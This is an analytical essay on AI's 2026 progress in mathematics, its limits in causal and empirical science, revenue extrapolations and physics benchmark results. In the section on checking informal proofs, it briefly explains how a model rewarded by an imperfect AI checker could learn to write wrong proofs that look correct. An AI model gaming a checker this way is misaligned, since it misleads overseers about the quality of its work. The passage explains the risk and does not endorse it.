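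Lean's library already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof did not test translation. A system that writes its own practice problems has to translate each new statement correctly without a person checking it. If it drops a 2, as in the even-number example, the training program rewards the model for proving something trivial.

Hilton didn't think these abilities explained the progress up to 2025. He expected them to matter more as models passed human level, and considered translation basically a coding problem. In *Import AI 442*, Clark (2026) describes general-purpose models taking over from specialised ones in mathematics, which is consistent with Hilton's view.

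### Why other work would take longer

For comparison, Hilton points to AI's unimpressive record at managing a small business. AI has improved at coding, which mixes easily checked tasks with others, about as fast as at mathematics or slightly more slowly. His impression is that the easily checked tasks drove this improvement and that some skill carried over to the rest, but he offers no measurements.

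Where too little skill carries over, companies will eventually have to collect expensive feedback from the real world. A model that needs 20 rounds of practice and correction finishes in 20 minutes if each round takes a minute, but needs ten years if each round means running a shop for six months to test a pricing policy. Opening a thousand shops gives more data in each round but doesn't make the rounds shorter. Hilton thinks a lag of two to five years or more is plausible, though this estimate is a judgement and not the result of a model. Companies would first have to build the means of collecting such data, whereas mathematics already has nearly everything it needs.

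In July 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said that many of the obstacles to AI doing research mathematics also kept it from doing other jobs (quoted in Willison, 2025). These included difficulty with long-term planning and consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. If so, a system that overcame them in mathematics should soon overcome them in other work.

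AI companies may have since overcome Litt's obstacles in general, or they may have avoided them only in mathematics, because attempts there are easy to check. The Navier–Stokes result looks more like the second case, because a search by thousands of agents is much less useful in a field where nobody can tell which attempts have worked.

### Whether AI can check informal proofs

The main reply in the thread was that Hilton relied too much on formal proof. One commenter guessed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the 2025 Olympiad by making AI better at checking informal proofs, without using a formal language in training. People have mostly improved at mathematics in the same way. The commenter argued that if AI can check informal proofs reliably, the same method may work for other tasks that are fairly easy to check, such as many in software engineering. AI would then become very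 capable in those fields too, including some that matter more to the economy.

Hilton agreed about the Olympiad but suspected that the training still depended on known answers, which run out once a model passes human level. He also thought AI judges were less robust than human ones.

This matters more as problems get harder. Suppose an AI checker accepts every correct proof and 1% of the incorrect ones. Of the 150 attempts in the earlier example, 3 are correct. The checker accepts those 3 and, on average, about 1.5 of the others, so about a third of the proofs it accepts are wrong. On a problem that the model solves once in a thousand attempts, it accepts about ten wrong proofs for every correct one. A model trained on the checker's results would learn to write wrong proofs that look correct, a form of reward hacking. A checker that works well on Olympiad problems could be useless on major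 open problems unless it improved along with the model.

Little is public about how the leading companies check informal proofs. Redwood Research quotes a statement that OpenAI's Olympiad result came from a general-purpose language model and "not a specific formal math system". That supports the commenter's guess but doesn't show how OpenAI decided which proofs to reward.

First Proof provides indirect evidence on how well AI can check informal proofs. In October, ProofCouncil, which has models check each other's work, did better than GPT-6 Astra alone, but its mix of models and higher spending may explain the difference. In June, referees had noticed systems passing quickly over the hardest step, a gap that a reliable checker should catch. The teams behind the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results both released Lean versions. By late 2026, AI could probably check informal proofs well enough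 to help with problems whose proofs run to a dozen pages, but no company had shown that it could do without formal proof on the largest problems.

Other kinds of office work may also become easier to check. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicts that people will attach checklists to their documents, in which AI systems confirm that the facts are accurate and the argument is consistent. An AI system could check a legal brief this way, but it couldn't find out whether a diet works by reading the diet plan. Even in software, where testing is routine, Alperen Keles doubts that two people would write the same tests for the same system, because people differ over what needs checking.

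Hilton partly agrees with the commenter. He expects easily checked software tasks to progress almost as fast as mathematics, but thinks that most tasks in the economy are harder to check. Companies could redesign those tasks to suit AI, though this might take longer than waiting for AI to improve. Reliable informal checking would therefore shorten the delay more for work that an expert can judge by reading than for work that can be judged only by its results.

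### The years in between

Hilton expects the formal sciences (mathematics, theoretical computer science and theoretical physics) to change completely. Progress would be widespread but uneven, since some open problems are just beyond human reach and others may be impossible. Specialists may also receive proofs faster than they can absorb them. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that he was "in awe" when he read an OpenAI paper on a problem in quantum computing theory, but that the interesting ideas were buried deep in the paper and the Lean proof gave him no understanding.

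Hilton thinks the applied fields most affected might be cryptography, software verification and programming languages. Cryptography relies on certain mathematical problems being hard, so a system that solves hard problems could break codes as well as improve them. According to Willison, Anthropic has already used Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses, for $100,000 in computing.

In an earlier scenario, *A history of the future, 2025-2040* by the blogger L Rudolf L (2025), mathematics is also automated first. Google DeepMind solves a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 or 2026, almost entirely with AI, which has little immediate effect on anyone but mathematicians. The company then applies its system to proving software correct. By 2028 such proofs take minutes, but many companies don't use them because unverified AI-written code is cheaper.

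Also in 2028, physicists and AI find a mathematical framework that unites general relativity with quantum mechanics, but only expensive experiments can decide between its versions. A reader objected that physicists already have plenty of frameworks but lack data from energies far higher than any machine they could build would reach. Rudolf replied that he was no expert and had assumed AI with extreme mathematical ability would make some breakthrough in the hard sciences.

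Rudolf's timing for the Millennium Prize problem was good, although OpenAI, not Google DeepMind, announced the Navier–Stokes result in September 2026. Scientific American called Navier–Stokes only the second such problem anyone had solved. In June, the 17 participants in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had given a much later median date of December 2035, but their question also required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. It is too early to judge Rudolf's prediction that the effects elsewhere would be small.

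Hilton doesn't think a lack of theorems is the main bottleneck in most experimental sciences. He expects some benefit for experimental physics and computational chemistry, but thinks progress elsewhere would depend more on coding, robotics and less well-defined tasks. A commenter suggested that some industries may build and test prototypes only because mathematicians are slow and expensive. In the commenter's example, a company that now spends six months and $50,000 on a prototype might go through dozens a day for $1,000 if mathematics were solved. The commenter couldn't name such an industry but thought there was a decent chance one existed.

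Hilton expects large effects on jobs and politics even with economic growth below 10%. He adds that the whole period might last only a few years.

### What AI revenue implies about the delay

Hilton also used revenue to estimate how soon broad automation could arrive. In 2025 AI companies were earning tens of billions of dollars a year, which he put at around 0.01% of world output. OpenAI, which has an incentive to be optimistic, projected tenfold growth over four years. Hilton extended this for another four years:

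0.01% × 10 × 10 = 1% of world output by 2033

He took this as a reason to doubt that AI would be automating more than a few percent of the economy by then.

Tenfold growth in four years is about 78% a year, so his path reaches only 0.018% in 2026. Reported revenue is far higher. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) gives the company's annualised revenue at the end of July, and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) cites unnamed sources for a figure from late September. Together the two companies would be earning about $135 billion a year, or 0.11% of world output of roughly $120 trillion.

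| Year | Hilton's path | Same growth from the 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.01% | |
| 2026 | 0.018% | 0.11% |
| 2029 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 2030 | 0.18% | 1.1% |
| 2033 | 1% | 6% |

These figures are unaudited run rates, which project recent sales over a full year and so exceed what a growing company has earned in the past twelve months. In mid-August, The Business Times put OpenAI's run rate at just over $40 billion, and a rise to $70 billion in under seven weeks would be extraordinary. Even with the lower figure, the two companies' revenue is about 0.09% of world output. Hilton's starting point was also low, since $30 billion would have been nearer 0.03%. From 0.03%, his path still reaches only about 0.05% in 2026.

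The revenue argument therefore no longer supports his dates. At the growth rate he assumed, revenue would pass 1% of world output around 2030, three years earlier than he calculated, and reach about 6% in 2033. Growth could slow well before then, but simple extrapolation now suggests more automation by 2033 than he thought likely.

Revenue is a weak measure of automation because it depends on price. Suppose wages make up half of world output, and AI takes over half of all paid work at a tenth of the wage. AI companies would then earn only 2.5% of world output (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1). High revenue could also come mainly from a few fields. If customers are paying mostly for code, which is relatively easy to check, the growth in revenue is compatible with Hilton's explanation of why mathematics came first. Mathematics has also advanced faster than he expected, so the delay between automating mathematics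 and automating most other work could be as long as he thought but start earlier.

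## The view that empirical and causal fields need data no proof can supply

Hilton expects other work to lag behind mathematics because AI learns slowly where answers are hard to check. A different objection, which would hold even for an AI system that never made an error in reasoning, is that a proof shows only what follows from its assumptions. That is enough in mathematics, but in physics, medicine or economics someone also has to find out whether the assumptions are true of the world.

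### Proof and confirmation

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, implies that starlight passing close to the Sun bends twice as much as a Newtonian estimate gives. A mathematician can derive both figures without error, so Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues had to observe a solar eclipse in 1919 to learn which was right. Farmer (2026), in *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics*, uses this case to argue that neither AI nor a human theorist can settle a question about nature without observations.

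Farmer gives less weight to general relativity's earlier success with Mercury, whose orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein's calculation gave the right number with nothing adjusted to fit, but astronomers had known that number for decades. An AI system trained on published results is in the same position. It may find a theory that agrees with every known measurement, but several rival theories may do so too. String theory and loop quantum gravity are such rivals in quantum gravity.

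Some people who expect AI to automate science also accept this distinction. Ross King built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them with its own laboratory equipment and revised them. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) writes that progress towards automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule. But he says that an AI mathematician can prove only that a conclusion follows from a model, and that experiments are needed to show that the model describes the physical world. He expects AI scientists to use proof to certify their deductions and check their algorithms.

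He makes a similar distinction for simulations. Verification means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means checking that the equations are the right ones. An AI system that is good at mathematics could verify a climate model by itself, but it would have to compare the model's output with measurements to validate it.

In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Frank (2026) compares mathematics with chess, since both have formal rules that a machine can apply step by step. He thinks AI can help design experiments but can't anticipate what new ones will reveal. If he means that nobody can predict a result, he goes too far, because Einstein predicted the bending of starlight. But reasoning alone could not show that his prediction was correct. Frank also argues that nobody could derive mountains or societies from axioms, and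 that scientists have to live in the world to know what needs explaining. This objection is weaker than the need for experiments, because an AI system can learn from text and photographs that mountains exist.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided questions about cause and effect into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defined the levels exactly and proved how they are related.

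| Level | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | P(Y given X) | Do people who have taken aspirin have more headaches than others? |
| Doing | P(Y given do(X)) | If I take an aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| Imagining | P(Y if X had been different, given what happened) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

People who have taken aspirin probably have more headaches, because a headache is the usual reason for taking it, but that doesn't mean aspirin causes headaches. The "do" in the notation marks an intervention, in which someone sets the value of X instead of observing it.

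Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented medical example. Doctors treat some patients with a drug, and 74% of them survive, compared with 32% of the others. These figures make the drug look effective, but only 25% of patients would survive if doctors gave it to everyone, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one. The drug saves patients who have a natural resistance to the disease and kills the rest. Most resistant patients have high blood pressure, and doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with that condition, so it mostly goes to the people it helps.

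The third level concerns particular patients. Of those who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have survived with it. No experiment can measure this directly, because nobody can go back and treat a patient who has died. Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate it only because they invented the example and know exactly how it works.

### Two models with identical observations

Suppose two lamps, X and Y, always go on and off together. In Model A, a fair coin flip determines whether X is on, and X switches Y on and off. In Model B, a hidden fair coin flip controls both lamps, and neither lamp affects the other.

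| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both lamps on, if nobody interferes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both lamps off, if nobody interferes | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Y on, if someone forces X on | 1 | 1/2 |

Every observation has the same probability under both models, so a researcher who watches the lamps a billion times learns nothing about which model is right. A proof wouldn't help her either. She could prove in Lean that forcing X on makes Y come on with probability 1 in Model A and 1/2 in Model B, but both theorems are true whichever way the lamps are wired.

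An experiment settles the matter quickly. Suppose she forces X on ten times, with a new coin toss each time, and Y comes on every time. Model A made that certain. Under Model B the probability was

(1/2)^10 = 1/1024

If she thought the models equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 1,024 to 1 in favour of A. If B is true, she will need two trials on average to see Y stay off, and one such result rules out A.

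In a third possible model, the coin controls Y and X copies Y. Forcing X on then leaves Y on half the time, just as in Model B. To tell this model from Model B, she has to force Y on and watch X.

The causal hierarchy theorem extends this example to causal models in general. For a given model, one level "collapses" to a lower one if every model that agrees with it on the lower level also agrees with it on the higher one. If doing collapsed to seeing, observations would be enough to predict the effect of any intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the levels almost never collapse, meaning that a causal model picked at random from any smooth probability distribution has zero probability of containing a collapse. Exceptions exist, just as a number picked at random between 0 and 1 could be exactly 0.5.

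In all the exceptions, the facts about doing settle all the facts about imagining. Model A is one of them, because experiments show that Y always takes the same value as X, and this also settles what Y would have been if X had been different. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) says that "correlation never implies causation absent assumptions", meaning that the facts about seeing never settle all the facts about doing, for any model.

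Bareinboim and colleagues add that neither more computing power nor more data from the lower level can make up for the missing information. So the gap would remain no matter how good AI became at mathematics. But they warn against reading the theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible, and much of their work is about the assumptions that make it possible.

### How many experiments it takes

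The theorem doesn't specify how many experiments a researcher needs, and the number can be small. *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) proves that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to find all the causal relations among N variables if each experiment can randomise many variables at once. For 16 variables, that is five experiments. If each experiment can randomise only one variable, the bound is N − 1, or 15. The proof assumes that there are no hidden variables, so it doesn't cover Model B, which has a hidden coin.

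*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much observations can leave undetermined about causes. One of its constructions works like a set of 21 lamps. A coin controls the main lamp, and ten middle lamps copy the main lamp. Each of ten end lamps comes on only if the main lamp and every middle lamp wired to it are on. The 100 possible wires between middle and end lamps allow 2^100, or about 10^30, different wirings. In all of them, the 21 lamps go on and off together when nobody interferes.

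Ten interventions are enough to find the right wiring. The researcher forces each middle lamp off in turn, waits until the coin turns the main lamp on, and notes which end lamps stay dark. The main lamp is on half the time, so she needs about two trials for each middle lamp, or about 20 in total. This few are enough because she already knows everything about the lamps except the wires, and because the lamps never malfunction. A biologist studying genes would need far more trials, because the measurements are noisy and there are many possible hidden causes.

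Knowledge of causes can also take the place of experiments. Emadi shows that observations are nearly sufficient if the researcher knows which variables directly affect which, no hidden common causes exist, and every combination of values occurs some of the time. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) say in *Causal Inference* that the field requires assumptions that the study of associations does not. Researchers often take these assumptions from earlier experiments or expert knowledge. Bareinboim and colleagues note that in Newtonian physics and parts of molecular biology, scientists may know the mechanisms well enough to calculate the effect of an intervention without trying it.

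The argument therefore establishes that a causal conclusion needs an experiment or a causal assumption somewhere. That may not require many new experiments, and machines can run some of them, as the robot scientist Adam did.

### What AI could do with less data

King advises an AI scientist to choose experiments whose outcomes have very different probabilities under rival hypotheses. For the two lamps, forcing X on is such an experiment. He cites BATCHIE, a system that chooses which drug combinations to test. In a study of 206 drugs and 16 cell lines, it made useful predictions after running about 4% of the possible experiments. The cheapest sequence of experiments is generally too hard to compute, so better mathematics might help by providing better approximations.

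Choosing experiments well reduces the number needed, but it doesn't make each one shorter. A six-month pricing test in a shop still takes six months, and a cancer trial may take years even if an AI system picks the ideal one.

Researchers may not always have to wait for a new experiment, because a suitable one may have already happened. Suppose a city has 1,000 places on a training course and 3,000 applicants, and allocates the places by lottery. Comparing the later wages of winners and losers shows how being offered a place affects wages, although nobody set out to study it. King mentions policy changes and environmental variation as other sources of such natural experiments. An AI system could search government records for them far faster than an economist. It would still have to check that whatever decided who was affected had nothing else to do with the outcome, which is easy for a lottery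 but hard for most new laws.

Researchers can also extract more from ordinary records. In the invented medical example, the records show who had high blood pressure. Suppose the researcher knows that nothing else connects the doctors' choices with the patients' chances. She can then compare treated and untreated patients separately within each group. About 24% of patients have high blood pressure, and all of those who take the drug survive. Among the other 76%, about 1.6% of those who take it survive. If everyone took it, the survival rate would be

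0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 ≈ 0.25

This gives the correct figure, 25%, without an experiment. The same method gives 40% for withholding the drug from everyone. But if doctors also considered how ill a patient looked and didn't write it down, the answer could be wrong, and no one could detect the mistake from the records.

Deciding whether a set of assumptions and data is enough to answer a causal question is a mathematical problem. Bareinboim (2025) describes an inference engine that takes the question, the assumptions and the data, and determines whether the answer can be computed. AI that is good at mathematics should be good at this, and could examine thousands of old datasets that nobody has had time to analyse.

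Language models also get information about interventions from scientific papers, which report the results of experiments. Emadi suggests that his results help explain why training on observational data need not teach a model to predict interventions, but language models are not trained only on observational data. They still lack the results of experiments that nobody has done, such as those that would decide between theories of quantum gravity.

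### The Los Alamos argument

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at the Yale School of Management, argues in The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that the United States has already tried putting many geniuses in one place. Niels Bohr, Richard Feynman and Robert Oppenheimer worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos. The laboratory accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80% went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

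The figures are sound. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $74 million for Los Alamos, $1,188 million for Oak Ridge in Tennessee and $390 million for Hanford in Washington State. It lists another $70 million separately for research and development, but even with that included, research made up under 8% of the project's total cost.

Better thinking could have saved a lot of money even if it made up a small share of the cost. Oak Ridge had three plants that enriched uranium by different methods, partly because nobody could be sure which would work. The two largest cost $512 million and $478 million, each more than six times as much as Los Alamos. Knowing which method was best might have saved the price of a whole plant, but scientists would probably have needed experiments to find out.

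Los Alamos also illustrates a different problem from the one in the causal hierarchy theorem. The plants existed mainly to produce material, not data, so they are a better argument against the last step of the chain, from scientific results to economic output, than against the claim that AI could make the discoveries.

Particle physics has both problems, because physicists need expensive machines to get any data. Mukunda points out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2024 that it was unclear whether even superintelligence could make up for missing accelerator data.

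But data can also be cheap. In another of Mukunda's examples, Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the government to build an aircraft, which fell into the Potomac. The Wright brothers, who were bicycle mechanics, tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and built an aircraft that flew. The need for data will therefore slow AI down much more in some fields than in others.

### Economics and social science

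Economists often can't run the experiment they need, however much money they have. A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country and can't repeat the year with a different one. Researchers aren't allowed to raise some children in poverty to measure the effects. Where small trials are possible, their results may not hold for a large policy. If a training course helps 1,000 people get better jobs, some of those jobs may be ones that others would have got, so training a million people could raise wages by much less than the trial suggested.

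People can also change their behaviour when they learn of a theory about it. Suppose a tax office discovers that false returns contain more round numbers than honest ones, and starts to audit returns with round numbers. Once the rule becomes known, cheats will write £4,987 instead of £5,000, and the pattern will disappear. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships found in past data can break down when a government bases policy on them.

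King considers science well suited to AI partly because nature is "honest". An experimental sample doesn't try to deceive the scientist, but people in business, politics and war may. Bareinboim and colleagues note that physicists and chemists can often determine causal mechanisms quite precisely, but that doing so is especially hard when people are involved. An AI economist would therefore need new data after each major policy change, including changes it had recommended.

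Some social questions are easy to test, however. Internet companies routinely show different versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors, and an AI system could design and run such tests without human help.

Broad automation doesn't depend on solving the hardest of these questions. A payroll clerk or a lorry driver mostly uses knowledge of cause and effect that people already have, and AI could take over both jobs without knowing whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. So the need for data is a stronger objection to the claim that solving mathematics soon leads to solving the sciences than to the claim that AI will do most paid work. It also doesn't rule out that skill learned from mathematics, or faster AI research, will produce systems much better at collecting the data themselves.

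## Whether skill in mathematics carries over to other fields

One step in the argument is the claim that practice on mathematics makes an AI system better at other subjects. Harmonic and Axiom have staked their businesses on this claim. It is hard to test because companies train the leading models on many subjects at once.

### Why rising scores are not enough

Suppose a model scores 60% on a mathematics test and 40% on a chemistry test, and its successor scores 90% and 60%. Between the two releases the company may also have added chemistry papers to the training data, paid chemists to write practice questions and used more computing power. Any of these could explain the extra 20 points in chemistry. Comparing more models doesn't help if they all changed in the same way.

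If models' scores in mathematics and other fields rise together, that does not show that skill in mathematics causes the other gains. Testing this requires training a copy of a model on mathematics alone and comparing it with the original. If the copy's chemistry score rises from 40% to 46%, the gain could come from the mathematics or from something that any extra training would have taught, such as writing longer answers. Training a second copy for just as long on another subject would help to distinguish between these explanations.

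Whether skill carries over also depends on how a system does its mathematics. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for Olympiad geometry, pairs a language model with a program that works out everything that follows from the rules of geometry. The language model suggests extra points to draw, and the two take turns until they prove the result. The second version reached gold-medal standard. But the program knows only geometry, and Ju and Dong (2026) warn in their survey *AI for Mathematics* that such designs may not transfer even to other areas of mathematics without substantial changes. Transfer to other fields is therefore plausible only for general-purpose models.

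### Training on mathematics alone

Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first compared more than 20 publicly available models tuned for reasoning on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and following instructions. For most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains did not carry over to the other areas. This comparison has the flaw described above, since each developer had used different data and methods. So they also ran a controlled experiment, training a single model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics only, in two ways.

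Two methods of training a model on mathematics had different effects on its other abilities. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions word by word, while reinforcement learning rewards the model's own correct attempts. The model improved at mathematics and generalised well to other subjects after reinforcement learning, but often lost general abilities after supervised fine-tuning.

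Huan and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning changed the model internally far more than reinforcement learning did. This makes sense, because a model trained to copy someone else's solutions takes on their style along with their reasoning. After copying thousands of long derivations, it may respond to a request for a short thank-you letter with a page of analysis. Reinforcement learning mostly makes some of the model's existing behaviors more frequent, so it disturbs less of what the model could already do.

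The experiment is good evidence that training a model on mathematics can help it in other fields. But the training method determined whether it helped or hurt, so training on mathematics does not guarantee a benefit. The model, with 14 billion parameters, is also small by 2026 standards, and the effect could be larger or smaller in the systems that proved that year's theorems.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) examined which fields gain from training in others. It used about 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Models improved readily at mathematics, code and science when trained on other domains, but improved meaningfully at logic, simulation and tables only when trained directly on the domain in question.

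They attributed the difference to pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. That text includes a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and much less of the other three. If they are right, reinforcement learning on mathematics helps a model use what it has already read about chemistry, but can't make up for what it hasn't read. Transfer would then be strongest in subjects with a large published literature and weak in subjects few people have written about in public, such as the internal procedures of an insurance company.

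Both experiments also measured transfer with tests that a computer could mark, so they don't show whether practice on proofs helps with work that nobody can judge until much later.

Evidence about people gives little support to the idea that mathematical skill carries over to other fields. Psychologists have searched for more than a century for "far transfer", in which training in one field improves performance in a very different one. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviewed studies of chess, music and memory training and found that the benefits for other abilities were small and tended to disappear when the comparison group also did something new. Hilton has remarked that specialised mathematical skill transfers little. Skills do sometimes transfer between fields that share a method. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988) found that graduate students of psychology became much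 better at statistical reasoning about everyday events, while chemistry students did not. However, language models learn so differently from people that experiments in training them should count for more than this evidence.

### Fifty unpublished physics problems

Skill in mathematics seems most likely to carry over to theoretical physics, which uses the same tools. In May 2026 Suvrat Raju, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got the answer wrong but did better than he expected. He and a colleague then asked other physicists for similar problems (Kagan-Kans, 2026, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*).

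*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 50 problems, which it describes as "turn-the-crank" research. Contributors took a known technique and applied it to a new case. In one problem, an agent (a model with access to tools) has to adapt a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. It has to find or recall the paper, change the equations, and write a program that solves them without failing at the points where they become singular. One of that paper's authors needed about a day. The answer to every problem is a number, or a short list of numbers, that would be very hard to guess. The organisers did not remove problems just because AI could solve them, so the test was not designed to make AI look bad.

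They gave each agent one attempt at each problem, with no hints, first with web search and then without.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

With web search, Astra's answers cost $116 in total, or about $2.30 a problem. In September Raju had told a colloquium that leading models solved about 60% of the problems. Astra at first scored nearly 90% on the full set. According to Kagan-Kans, the organisers then showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, and it replied that the mistakes were in the solutions. The experts checked and agreed, which raised the score to 98%. Four or five of the 50 expert answers had evidently been wrong. The one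 problem that no agent solved was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and it depends partly on a play on words.

The small difference between the two columns matters more for the transfer link than the top score does. Many of the problems need detailed formulas from particular papers, so an agent without web search must have remembered them. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. They also can't rule out that some answers leaked, because a few contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems. Practice on theorems may have made Astra better at using the formulas, but it learned the formulas themselves from physics. Even with web search, the weaker agents sometimes misused a formula. On the black-hole problem, for example, Gemini and GLM applied the original paper's five-dimensional formulas without adapting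 them.

Recall can't be the whole explanation, because the strongest models can also solve problems in which the physics has been changed. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 63 problems that ask for a derivation of a published result and 43 that ask what would follow if the theory's conditions were different. Scores ranged from 49% to 68% on the published results and from 19% to 74% on the altered problems. The two sets may differ in difficulty, but a model that only repeated what it had read would have done badly on the second.

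The same researchers used their method of generating problems to produce training data in theoretical physics. Training on these problems raised a small Qwen model's score on FrontierScience, OpenAI's test of scientific reasoning, from 61% to 72%, so the gain did not depend on transfer from mathematics. A company can do the same in any field where it can generate problems and mark the answers, which is another reason why good physics scores are weak evidence that skill in mathematics carries over.

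The physics results therefore don't show whether Astra is good at these calculations because practice on mathematics carried over or because its developers could train it directly on similar problems with checkable answers. Five of the 50 problems concerned random processes and biological physics. Astra solved all five, but they were also calculations, so they reveal little about whether it could plan a biology experiment.

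### From a calculation to a research project

A model's scores in physics are hard to compare with its scores in biology or on long office tasks. If a model scored 98% in physics and 40% in biology, the biology questions might be harder, the marking stricter or the answer key worse. A more informative test keeps the field and the model the same and changes how much of the work the model has to do.

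*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks from 42 physicists, each based on a project that took the contributor at least two weeks. An AI agent receives the kind of instructions that a professor gives at the start of a project. It has to read the literature, choose a method, do the analysis and write a paper. A program checks the numerical results, and a separate AI reviewer marks the work against criteria written by the contributor. Some criteria are "blockers", and failing any one of them fails the whole attempt. Each model had three attempts at every task.

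| | TheoPhysEval | FrontierPhysics |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | An exact question | A project outline, sometimes with data |
| What it has to produce | One or more numbers | Numerical results and a paper |
| Original human effort | About a day | At least two weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra, correct numbers | 98% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra, full pass | Not applicable | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, correct numbers | 92% | 46% |
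| Claude Opus 5.5, full pass | Not applicable | 27% |

Most of the drop occurs before anyone judges the writing. Astra got all the numbers right in 39% of its attempts, compared with 98% on the shorter problems, and the blockers account for the remaining fall to 23%. The tasks are longer and include experimental and computational physics, so the comparison is imperfect. But the same two models, working in the same science, do much worse when they have to decide what to calculate.

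Low scores on physics tests have been misleading before. In November 2025 the best result on CritPt, a set of 71 unpublished research problems, was 9.1%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 still fail at complex physics tasks*. Researchers at Yale University and elsewhere later examined 250 answers that six physics tests, including CritPt, had marked wrong. They found only 12 genuine physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. The other failures came from faulty questions, ambiguous definitions and bad marking. After the corrections, one model's CritPt score rose from about 32% to 94%, though the second figure covers only the 54 problems the researchers kept and allows four attempts at each.

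Marking errors don't explain Astra's low FrontierPhysics scores. Contributors and organisers read all 168 of Astra's attempts from one round, run at a slightly lower effort setting, and found nine that the graders had wrongly failed. Counting those as passes raises Astra's score in that round from 15% to 20%. You et al. also had the AI reviewer mark the physicists' own papers for 33 of the tasks. The papers scored 96% on average, so people can meet the standard.

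The physicists classified the failures, and could give an attempt more than one label. The most common problem was a lack of rigour, in 48% of the failed attempts, followed by poor physical intuition (34%), weak use of the literature (27%) and not following the instructions (26%). Mistakes in the physics itself were less common. A typical lapse in rigour was a check that depended on the assumption it was supposed to test. For instance, if an agent assumes that a camera lens doesn't distort the image, and tests its analysis on simulated pictures from a lens without distortion, the analysis will pass however much the real lens distorts.

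This counts against the transfer link, because rigour is what people most expect mathematics to teach. Astra had just solved seven of First Proof's ten research problems. If practice on proofs had given it a general habit of looking for gaps, that habit should have helped here. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody has run the same tasks on a version of Astra that had never practised mathematics, which might have done even worse. But it suggests that much of a model's rigour in mathematics depends on being given the exact statement and a checker.

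Claude Opus 5.5 passed 45% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, compared with 27% in a single attempt. In mathematics, Lean would identify the successful attempt. Here, the graders needed reference values and marking criteria from a physicist who had already finished the project, which a scientist starting on an open question would not have.

### What physicists still do themselves

Chandra and colleagues place calculation late in the scientific process. A physicist first constructs a theory of some part of the world, then chooses a question about it, and then turns that question into something that can be calculated. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is just as interesting. In their experience, current agents are poor at changing direction like this and, when asked for new problems, concentrate on details that people find dull. The researchers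 admit that they can't measure any of this and that others may have had different experiences.

A calculation that Claude completed in September illustrates the distinction. Matt von Hippel, a former specialist in the field, had challenged AI companies to calculate a scattering amplitude, which gives the probability that colliding particles will come out in a particular way. Physicists build up amplitudes from a series of corrections called loops, each much harder than the last, and he asked for nine loops in a simplified theory of particles. Anthropic staff gave Claude a one-sentence problem and then mostly told it to keep going. The computing cost one or two thousand dollars, and Lance Dixon, an expert with independent ways to test the result, confirmed it. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, points out in *Some HEP-TH News* (2026) that Claude had apparently used known methods.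 People value such amplitudes mainly as clues to a deeper formulation of the theory, and he doesn't know whether this one helps to find it.

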